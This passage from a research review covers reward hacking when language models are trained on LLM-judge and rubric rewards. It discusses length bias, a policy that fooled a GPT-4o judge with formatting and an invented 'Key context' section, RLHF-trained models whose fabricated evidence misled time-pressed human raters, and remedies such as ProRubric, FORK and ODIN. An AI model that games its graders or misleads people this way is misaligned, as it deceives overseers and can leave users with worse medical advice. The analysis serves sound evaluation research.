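| Majority of the four models | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 83% (95 of 115) |
| Majority of the three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% | 85% (76 of 89) |

The trained model's wins exceeded its losses by 50 points with model judges and 42 with human judges, so most of the gain remained when people judged. Among decided pairs, people preferred the trained model slightly more often than the model judges did. Detecting a 60% preference would take 195 decided pairs, and there were only 89, but the preference here was much larger. Its uncertainty range, based on the choice of prompts, is about 77% to 91%.

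The higher number of human ties partly reflects the method. People could choose "tie", while a model's verdict also became a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. The results also don't show whether people and models agreed on individual prompts. One majority preferred the trained model on 95 of the 150 prompts and the other on 76, but both could have preferred it on as few as 21.

Weng and colleagues recruited the three human raters, who were not experts, internally and call the comparison a diagnostic check. The instructions asked the raters to consider completeness, factuality and writing quality, among other things, but did not mention conciseness. The results don't include answer lengths, so readers can't tell whether the people and the models were both rewarding longer answers. One of the four judges came from the same family as the training judge, although its win rate of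 62.0% was close to the others' 56.7% to 60.0%.

Human judgments diverged from a model judge's in an earlier study of essays. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one language model both edit and judge 23 college application essays. The model scored each essay, suggested changes and then rewrote it, for five cycles. The researchers did not train any weights, so the pressure to raise the judge's scores came only from the text of the conversation.

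The researchers recruited 23 people with a background in the humanities and tested them on essays of known quality. Each version of an essay was scored from 1 to 10 by three of them, using the same rubric as the judge, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. With GPT-3.5 as author and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still higher than the human scores, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

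A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. The inflation therefore seems to have come from the shared conversation rather than a fixed bias in the model. A fresh copy is a weaker check on a trained policy, because what the policy learned in training affects every new answer.

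### What a length-controlled win rate estimates

When people prefer the trained model, a developer may still want to know how much of the preference comes from length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* estimates this for a judge's verdicts with a regression. It predicts the chance that model $m$ beats a baseline model $b$ on prompt $x$:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

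The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The $\theta$ terms are the strengths of the two models. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the models' answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi$ is the effect of length on the verdict. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The last term, where $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, allows for prompts that suit one model better than the other. After fitting the formula to the verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all prompts.

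Suppose the difference in strength is −0.20, $\phi$ is 0.80, the trained model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the prompt term is zero. The length term is 0.80 × tanh(1), or 0.61, so the predicted win rate is σ(−0.20 + 0.61), or 60%. If the answers were the same length, the length term would be zero and the predicted win rate would be σ(−0.20), or 45%.

The researchers tested the method by asking the same models for concise, ordinary or detailed answers. An ideal measure would give these answers different scores only if their useful content differed.

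| Model and measure | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, raw win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The control removed most of GPT-4 Turbo's advantage from detail, but less of Claude 2.1's. The remaining differences could be bias that the regression did not remove, or they could reflect something useful that the concise answers left out.

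The control also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's human ranking, but this improvement was measured on only 38 models and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

### What length control cannot remove

The regression can separate length from strength only if the difference in length varies. Training can remove that variation by making every answer longer by a similar amount. If the trained model's answers were always one standard deviation longer, the 60% win rate in the example could come from a weaker model helped by length, with a length-controlled win rate of 45%, or from a stronger model not helped by length, with one of 60%. Both would fit the data equally well, so the regression could not distinguish them.

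*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this problem and suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers to create the missing variation. AlpacaEval's safeguard, which discourages large values of $\phi$, makes the problem worse for a uniformly padded policy because the regression tends to attribute a win to the model's strength before its length.

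The safeguard is meant to stop developers from exploiting the correction. In one test, the researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Without the safeguard, the regression attributed the losses to length and estimated a win rate of 25.9%. With it, the estimate was 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

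Length control can also hide real improvements. If a trained model wins because its answer now lists the signs that a feverish child needs a doctor, the added sentences make the answer both longer and better. Setting the length term to zero may subtract some of that benefit from the win rate. Length-controlled win rates estimate how models would compare if their answers were equally long, which may not matter to a reader who would prefer the longer answer.

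A correction for length doesn't adjust for other features of style unless the regression includes terms for them. Chatbot Arena's style control includes terms for headings, lists and bold type, but these don't account for an invented source or a persuasive claim that the answer meets every requirement. Liu and colleagues' persuasive policies still scored highly on Arena-Hard-V2 after a correction for style.

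### Fixed charges for length

Medical benchmarks have begun to use a simpler correction. HealthBench Professional, a newer test in the HealthBench series, subtracts a fixed amount for every character beyond 2,000 and adds the same amount for every character below. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, writes the rule as

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c(\ell - 2000)$$

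where $s$ is the rubric score from 0 to 1, $\ell$ is the length of the answer in characters and $c$ is the charge per character. The charge is 0.0000294 on HealthBench Professional, so a 4,000-character answer loses 5.9 points out of 100. For HealthBench Hard, the report uses a charge of 0.0000784, and the same answer loses 15.7.

Correcting for length can change which model ranks first. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and had an adjusted score of 25.3, while GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged about 1,700 characters and had an adjusted score of 41.2. The scores before adjustment, calculated from the lengths, were about 41.7 for KMed-31B and 38.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so KMed-31B was ahead before the length penalty.

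Benchmark designers choose where a length penalty starts and how large it is, and their choices differ. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adjusts scores around the median length of ten models' answers, which was 1,151 characters for its standardised cases. An answer with a safety-critical error still scores zero however short it is, so a dangerous answer can't earn points for brevity.

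Developers can also tune a system to a benchmark's length penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose developers told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, which cut its average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789. On HealthBench Professional, that reduction raises the adjusted score by 4.7 points even if the answers meet the same criteria. Readers may also benefit from the shorter answers, but the adjusted score alone can't show whether they do. In the developers' data, answers below 2,000 characters had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000.

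A fixed penalty on length treats a useful warning and a repeated sentence alike. To find out whether readers value the extra text, a developer can have people compare answers that both models wrote within the same word limit, then compare answers written without a limit. If people prefer one model only when there is no limit, the preference comes from the extra text, and the developer can ask them whether they wanted it.

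### Diagnosing a suspicious score

When questions have known answers, a developer can investigate a judge without recruiting raters. The blog post *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that arose by accident. Su was training four models with four mixtures of rewards, and one of the 16 runs behaved strangely. In that run, Qwen3-4B learned to answer factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and GPT-4o rewarded each answer it judged to match the reference answer.

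Su had also kept SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, out of training. Around step 400, the share of SimpleQA answers judged correct began to climb, and it rose from about 5% to about 95%. This didn't happen in any other run. Because GPT-4o also judged the SimpleQA answers, the rise could have come from better answers or from a flaw in the judge.

Su first searched the answers for the reference answer or its main words. On 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the answers correct, but the search found a match in only 6.7%. For the untrained model, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%. The judged score therefore rose about sixfold without any sign of better answers. The search can miss a correct paraphrase or accept a wrong answer that mentions the right name, but neither fault would easily produce a gap this large.

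The judge might also have been inconsistent, so Su had it grade the same answers five more times. The scores stayed between 32.0% and 34.0%, and at least 95% of the answers got the same grade every time. Chance could not explain the high score, so the remaining explanation was some feature of the answers.

The trained model's answers were longer and full of headings, bold type and bullets. On HotpotQA, 59% had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. To test whether this style affected the judge, Su had GPT-4o reformat answers from several models without changing their content, then had them graded again. Su repeated the test with another reformatter, which the post calls "GPT-5 (o3)".

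| Answers from | Questions | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Model trained on mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Suspect model | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained model | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Model trained on mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
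| Suspect model | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

GPT-4o's reformatting raised the other models' scores by 7 to 13 points. The suspect model's score fell in three of its four tests, which fits Su's explanation that its answers already had the style the judge favoured. In the fourth test, on SimpleQA, its score rose 10 points after GPT-4o's reformatting, about as much as the other models' scores did. The post's claim that the suspect model's score barely moved is not true of this test.

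Formatting also seems to be only part of the cause. Reformatting raised the untrained model to only 17.3% or 20.0% on SimpleQA, well short of 31.3%. More than half of the suspect model's HotpotQA answers included an invented section headed "Key context", and false background may persuade a judge more than bullets do. The reformatters might also have corrected some answers, despite their instructions. Searching the reformatted text for the reference answers would have checked this, but the post doesn't report doing so.

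The 95% comes from the curve recorded during training, and the 31.3% comes from a fixed sample at the end. The post doesn't explain why they differ so much, so only the 31.3% should be compared with the 6.7%.

Su later replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt asking whether the two answers meant the same thing, and has not seen the problem again. The new prompt may have helped, but the problem was already rare. If one run in 16 failed by chance, 20 further runs would all succeed about 28% of the time. Repeating the original run with the old prompt would have been a better test, but Su did not report doing this.

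### Can people be fooled in the same way?

A comparison with human preference assumes that people can recognise the better answer, but they often have trouble doing so. For example, crowdworkers have rated false answers above short ones. If the policy's style raises its scores from both the judge and the raters, the two win rates will agree and both will be too high.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes such mistakes more common. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The correct answers came from people who had read the passages without a time limit and, for the programs,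 from a full set of tests.

For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. Neither task used an LLM judge to supply the rewards. Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but people approved them more often afterward. The last two columns cover questions that both models got wrong.

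| Task and reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong answers that people approved, before training | The same, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters remained careful. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Developers can be misled too, so their spot checks might miss the problem.

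The time limit probably made the reading task harder than most real comparisons. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read. Raters had only three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the original paper's training setup. They reviewed the code and report major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. In the blog version of their critique, they say they do not question the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

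The criticism concerns how the models came to write misleading answers, so the original study still shows that people under time pressure can approve wrong answers at very different rates depending on how a model argues. But the study is no longer good evidence that ordinary training makes models more misleading.

### Choosing the right standard

When a task has a known outcome, that outcome is a better standard than preference. Programs can be run against tests, and factual answers can be compared with a reference. These checks can also miss errors. The programs that Wen and colleagues rewarded for passing two simple tests often failed the full set.

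Experts are the better raters when an ordinary reader can't see the mistakes. A parent can say whether advice on a fever was easy to follow, but may not notice that the dose is wrong. A doctor who notices the error may tolerate three paragraphs of background that the parent would have to search through. So it makes sense to have doctors check accuracy and parents judge clarity and length, instead of asking either group for one overall verdict.

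The right time limit for raters depends on what the developer wants to know. A short limit shows what a hurried user would choose or believe, while raters with unlimited time and access to sources can better judge which answer is correct. The most informative design gives the same pairs of answers to both kinds of rater. If a trained model wins with hurried raters but loses with careful ones, its answers have become more convincing without becoming better.

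A developer can test advice and explanations by measuring how well people can use them. For example, one group of parents reads the untrained model's answer about a fever, and another group reads the trained model's. Each parent then states the dose and the warning signs that call for a doctor, and the developer records how many get them right and how long they take. Useful detail should help more parents answer correctly. Padding should only make them take longer, and a disclaimer that replaces the warning signs should leave parents unable to name them.

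## Which changes to the reward curb padding and hedging, and what do they cost?

When training makes a policy's answers longer and worse, penalising length works if length itself is the problem. But if the policy pads its answers because padding makes up for reward lost on a mistake, the penalty will reduce the padding and leave the mistake.

### Is length the fault?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this on medical questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on rubrics of about 30 items. One language model, Doubao-mini, marked each item, and the reward was the weighted share of items met.

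Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the trained policy on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each prompt, so it resembles the training reward. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the person asking, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

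Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 during training, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria that applied.

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. Each trained result is an average of three runs:

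| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Summed items | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Summed items, length limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Summed items, weak KL penalty (0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Summed items, strong KL penalty (0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same items, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
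| ProRubric, the full method | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. This doesn't rule out an effect of length, because the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Training with the grouped items gives better evidence that, at these lengths, an answer's content mattered more than its length. It produced answers about 50% longer than those under the halved limit, yet their appropriateness was almost eight points higher.

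The strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the policy close to the untrained model. Coverage rose by only 1.8 points. The weak penalty reduced coverage with almost no benefit.

### How easy items make up for a missed decision

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever. A baby this young needs urgent medical care. The rubric has five items of equal weight, which fall into two groups:

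| Group | Item | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Says the baby needs urgent medical care | met | not met |
| Urgency | Names danger signs | met | met |
| Urgency | Explains why young babies are at greater risk | met | met |
| Home care | Advises regular feeds | not met | met |
| Home care | Advises light clothing | not met | met |
| | Reward if items are summed | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
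| | Reward if each group must hold together | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

If the item scores are summed, the long answer scores higher even though it leaves out the advice to get help, because its points for advice on feeding and clothing more than make up for the missing decision. If a group of items counts only when the answer meets every item in it, the long answer loses all its credit for urgency and the short answer scores higher.

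Grouping also changes which improvements are worth making. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the policy meets item $i$. With a sum, the expected reward rises with $p_i$ at a fixed rate, the item's share of the total weight. In a group with weight $W_k$ out of a total of $W$, the rate is

$$\frac{W_k}{W} \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where the product covers the other items in the group and assumes that the policy meets each item independently. Suppose the policy names danger signs 90% of the time, explains the risk 50% of the time and advises urgent care only 20% of the time. With a sum, raising any of these chances by 10 points adds 0.02 to the expected reward. With groups, 10 more points on danger signs add 0.006, while 10 more on urgent care add 0.027. The policy now gains most from fixing what it usually gets wrong.

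The researchers checked these incentives before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. On a scale of 0 to 100, mentioning a rubric item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore drop its main advice, mention one more item and earn a higher reward. When the researchers grouped the same items, mentioning one no longer raised the reward.

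### Items that must hold together

The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites the groups. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each rubric's items into two to five groups that follow the stages of a decision. It describes each group in a paragraph that ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the answer gets no credit for that group. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it sorted 32 items into four groups: recognising an emergency, possible causes, tests and clear communication. An answer gets no credit for the first group if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

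Grouping the original items without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in training, or about a third. ProRubric, which also includes failure clauses, recovered 10.8. The clauses therefore added only about two points, though they did penalize recommending a needless high-risk test.

Asking the judge for one overall mark worked just as well in medicine and needed no groups. It also did best in the tests by Gunjal and colleagues. The benefit therefore seems to come from no longer adding up separate verdicts, whether or not the items form strict groups. In science, however, the overall mark recovered no more than 3.2 points of an 11.2-point loss, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. (These figures use four general criteria that the researchers applied to every subject.)

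Training with ProRubric still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's and made answers more than three times as long. The reward still adds up the groups' scores, so the policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying another. Deleting the key recommendation also lowered the reward by only 2.2 points, possibly because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the relevant group and had no credit to lose.

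Ordinary fine-tuning worked better in medicine than any of these rewards. The researchers trained the model to imitate high-scoring answers released with the rubric dataset. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench coverage score was about the same as ProRubric's. But a larger model trained this way lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, while ProRubric gained 7.

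Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar reversal in medicine to what rubrics leave out. Omissions can't be the only cause, because in the grouping experiment the same items caused a smaller loss when the researchers combined them differently. But most of the loss remained, so omissions may still matter.

All these scores come from language models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). But by the scores of Doubao-lite, a model from the training judge's family, the original fall in appropriateness was 8 points instead of 28, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

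In comparisons without rubrics, the result depended on the subject and the judge. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model to the policy trained on summed items, leaving out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
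| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, preferred the trained policy in dialogue and writing, so summed rubrics don't damage every kind of answer. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric to the untrained model, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80% of decided pairs. No human raters compared the answers.

### Penalties on length

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token, much as some medical benchmarks do for every extra character. Suppose a rubric has 30 equal items, each adding 0.033 to the reward, and the penalty is 0.02 per 100 tokens. A 15-token reminder to drink fluids is penalized 0.003, so it still raises the reward. A careful 200-token explanation of when to go to hospital is penalized 0.040, more than its item adds. The policy would learn to keep the reminder and drop the explanation.

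A length penalty therefore removes the text that adds the least reward per token, which may not be the text the reader needs least. This could explain why shorter answers were no more appropriate in the medical experiment, although the researchers there halved a length limit instead of penalizing every token.

A length penalty with a high threshold may have little effect. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, every policy trained on a judge's scores lost reward for answers longer than 4,096 tokens. The policy trained on summed items probably averaged around 3,000 tokens per answer, so most of its answers would have fallen below the threshold.

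### Reward models that ignore length

Another approach is to remove the preference for length from the reward model itself. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on human preferences to give each answer two scores. One score had to correlate with the answer's length and the other had to be uncorrelated with it, while their sum had to predict which answer people preferred. They then discarded the length score and trained the policy on the other.

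With the new reward model, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on human preferences fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. In pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, so the new model still scored the wrong answer higher in most of those pairs.

Eight college students compared policies trained with ODIN against policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The policies in each comparison wrote answers of similar average length. The students preferred the ODIN policies at all three lengths tested, by the widest margin for the longest answers. The sample was small, with 60 prompts per comparison, but there is little other human evidence for any of these remedies.

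ODIN's training measures a linear relationship between length and reward. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to predict the reward from length alone, allowing a relationship of any shape. The reward rose steeply with length for short answers, levelled off for longer ones and sometimes fell slightly for the longest. A fixed penalty per token would therefore keep growing after the reward had stopped rising.

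Zhao and colleagues then trained the reward model so that its scores were unrelated to the small model's predictions. They report less verbose answers and a higher length-controlled win rate, as judged by GPT-4. Overall accuracy in predicting human preferences fell slightly, partly because people preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs and the new reward model could no longer rely on length. They also describe another successor, ALBM, which adjusts the correction to the prompt because some questions need longer answers than others.

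These methods remove only the preference for length. They also apply to reward models trained on pairs of answers, so an answer graded with a rubric can still earn credit for each added item.

### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

A rubric with mostly presence-based criteria measures how much of the wanted material an answer includes. Ryu and colleagues' reward, FORK, adds a measure of precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct.

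A language model splits the answer into sentences and matches them to rubric items. Each item has one credit, shared equally among the sentences that address it. If two sentences advise plenty of fluids, each gets half a credit. A sentence counts as necessary if its credits reach a threshold that the model sets for the answer. The model separately checks whether each sentence is correct.

The reward combines precision $P$ and coverage $C$:

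$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives coverage more weight. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, four of them necessary and correct, and covers 60% of the rubric by weight. With $\beta = 1$, the reward is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6), or 0.48. If the policy adds five unnecessary sentences, precision drops from 4/10 to 4/15 and the reward drops to 0.37. A reward for coverage alone would stay at 0.60.

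Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical rubrics with this reward and several alternatives. GPT-5.4, which they did not use in training, produced the scores. It also compared each policy with the untrained model, without access to the rubric.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Average length | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | |
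| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two general items on necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

With $\beta$ at 1.25, coverage was 35.8%, the same as with the coverage-only reward, and precision was still 49.0%. Adding two general items to the rubric barely helped, probably because the policy could make up for failing them by meeting others. The paper's abstract reports an improvement in win rate from 10.6% to 68.0%, but 10.6% is the win rate of OnlineRubrics, a different method that adds new criteria during training. The standard reward's win rate was 3.1%.

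FORK did worse than training on coverage alone when breadth was the goal. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, a policy trained with FORK on science rubrics covered 58.9% of the criteria, compared with 64.4% for the coverage-only policy. FORK also needs extra computation because the judge must split, match and check every answer.

The win rate may overstate how well FORK works, because GPT-5.4 was told to consider factual correctness, conciseness and relevance, which are close to what FORK rewards. The policy did even better under a second set of instructions, but the judge was still a language model. FORK also counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps meet the rubric. If the rubric leaves out an important warning, a sentence giving that warning counts as padding.

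### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues kept the summed reward but ignored a random selection of rubric items at each training step. Their method, Rubric Dropout, scores all the answers to one prompt on the same remaining items, so the answers are still compared fairly. It needs no extra calls to the judge.

Randomly leaving out scoring items is meant to make tricks that target only a few items unreliable. Suppose one answer beats the others by meeting a single item worth 10 points, while another beats them by meeting ten items worth one point each. If half the items are left out, the first answer leads by 10 points half the time and has no lead otherwise, while the second usually leads by around five. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism. The same reasoning suggests that padding that meets many small items should still raise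 the reward.

The reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the 8-billion-parameter policy higher scores late in training when half the items were left out (dropout). Between steps 400 and 600, the average score in medicine was 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without it. In science, it was 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without it. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it.

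The best scores during training changed much less. Dropout raised the peak from 31.2% to 31.5% in medicine and from 67.5% to 69.8% in science. A developer who checks regularly and keeps the best checkpoint would therefore gain little from dropout. Leaving out 60% of the items gave a lower late score than leaving out none.

A variant called Block Dropout leaves out similar items together, so that no near-duplicate remains to reward the same exploit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons. However, chance can shift scores considerably between runs. For the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine, one run with ordinary dropout averaged 26.2%, suggesting a gain of three points over the 23.2% average without dropout, but another averaged 23.1%, suggesting no gain.

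### Better criteria or different weights

A rubric can also fail by giving the same score to good and excellent answers. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that errors at the top of the scale do the most harm, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest. Suppose a reward ranks the worse half of all answers correctly but reverses the order of the better half. The highest score then goes to an answer of middling quality, and enough training will produce answers like it. If the reward reverses only the worse half, strong training still leads to the best answers.

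The researchers therefore refined each rubric using strong answers. Several leading models answered each prompt, and GPT-4.1 compared the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric. It added or revised criteria to distinguish them, then repeated the process with the new rubric. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base using the resulting rubrics, with GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge.

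On medical prompts, the refined rubrics raised the policy's win rate against a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, from 21.7% to 34.4%. The researchers deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge these comparisons, so that the two standards would match. On HealthBench, a more independent test with criteria written by physicians, the score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. Refining the rubrics with weaker models' answers gave 0.291, so the quality of the examples mattered.

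Longer answers can also raise a rubric score or a model judge's preference, so these gains don't show that the policy padded less. In tests by Ryu and colleagues, OnlineRubrics had the highest coverage of any method, 38.7%, but its answers averaged 8,736 characters and its win rate against the untrained model was only 10.6%.

Changing the weights of existing items has worked poorly in three experiments. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weight of critical items and removed the weight of formatting and duplicate ones, but appropriateness stayed at 25.3. Ryu and colleagues gave more weight to items that forbid faults, but the answers remained about as long as before. Yang and colleagues favoured items on which the policy's answers differ most, and the late score was 1.2 points lower than with no change. Under new weights, the policy can still use easy items to offset a hard one.

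### What happens to hedging?

The studies of these remedies mostly measured length, coverage and overall quality, so their effect on hedging has to be inferred from how each reward works. A precision reward would count a stock disclaimer as unnecessary if no rubric item requires it, but as necessary and correct if one does. Grouping would weaken the incentive to add a disclaimer on its own, because the disclaimer earns nothing unless the answer meets the rest of the group.

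A failure clause can also encourage hedging. In the car accident example, the group on possible causes carries just over half of the total weight, and an answer fails that group if it states a definitive diagnosis. This is sensible when nobody has examined the patient, but a similar clause on a question with a clear answer would teach the policy to list possibilities instead of answering. The penalty on ambiguous phrases in image captions has the opposite problem because it can discourage justified doubt.

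### When the correction goes too far

A reward that penalises length or errors more than omissions makes leaving things out the safest choice. Ryu and colleagues saw this when they replaced their FORK formula with a simple average of precision and coverage. Coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2%, not far above the untrained model's 22.6%. An answer with a precision of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.1 averages 0.50, but FORK with $\beta = 1$ gives it only 0.18. A policy trained on the average can therefore earn a good reward by saying very little.

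Training on the judge's overall preference caused a similar loss. The resulting policy won 65.4% of comparisons with the untrained model but covered eight percentage points less of the rubric than the policy trained on coverage alone. Image captions also lost facts when the reward penalized false claims more heavily, and some reward models built not to favor long answers came to prefer short wrong ones.

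Even an instruction to stay relevant can end up penalizing detail, but coverage did not fall in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which added one item to every rubric for addressing the question, staying in scope and suiting the person asking. The item raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with summed items and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. But it is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement on them was to be expected.

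The training judge also applied the new item badly. It failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. That rate rose to 81.7% when the researchers added rubric terms to the answers, but only to 57.1% when they deleted the key sentence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failed answers that had added detail and judged 67.3% of the failures unwarranted. Longer training on such verdicts could teach a policy to leave out detail that readers need.

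To detect over-correction, developers need to count omissions as well as measure length. Appropriateness alone would be a poor guide. The untrained model scored 54.1 on appropriateness with short, cautious answers that missed most of the detailed criteria, so a remedy that prevented all learning would get the same score.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Measured effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
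| Halved length limit | Long answers | 42% shorter; appropriateness 27.1 instead of 26.0, scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Coverage fell from 32.1 to 30.4 |
| Strong KL penalty | Any large change in the policy | Appropriateness 49.3 instead of 26.0, same judge | Little learning |
| ODIN | A reward model's preference for length | Eight students preferred its policies at similar lengths | Slightly less accurate on human preferences |
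| One overall mark | Easy items offsetting a missed decision | Appropriateness 36.7 instead of 26.0, scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Little benefit in science |
| ProRubric | Easy items offsetting a missed decision | Appropriateness 36.8 instead of 26.0, same judge | Slightly lower coverage on research questions; answers still long |
| FORK, β = 1 | Unnecessary or false sentences | Win rate against the untrained model 68.0% instead of 3.1%, judged by GPT-5.4 | Lower coverage; useful material outside the rubric counts as padding |
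| Rubric Dropout, half the items | Tricks that satisfy a fixed item | Late scores 2 points higher in medicine and 7 in science, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Little change in the best checkpoint; too much dropout lowers scores |
| Rubrics refined on strong answers | Ties between good and excellent answers | HealthBench score 0.351 instead of 0.300, graded by a language model | Needs several strong models' answers to every prompt |
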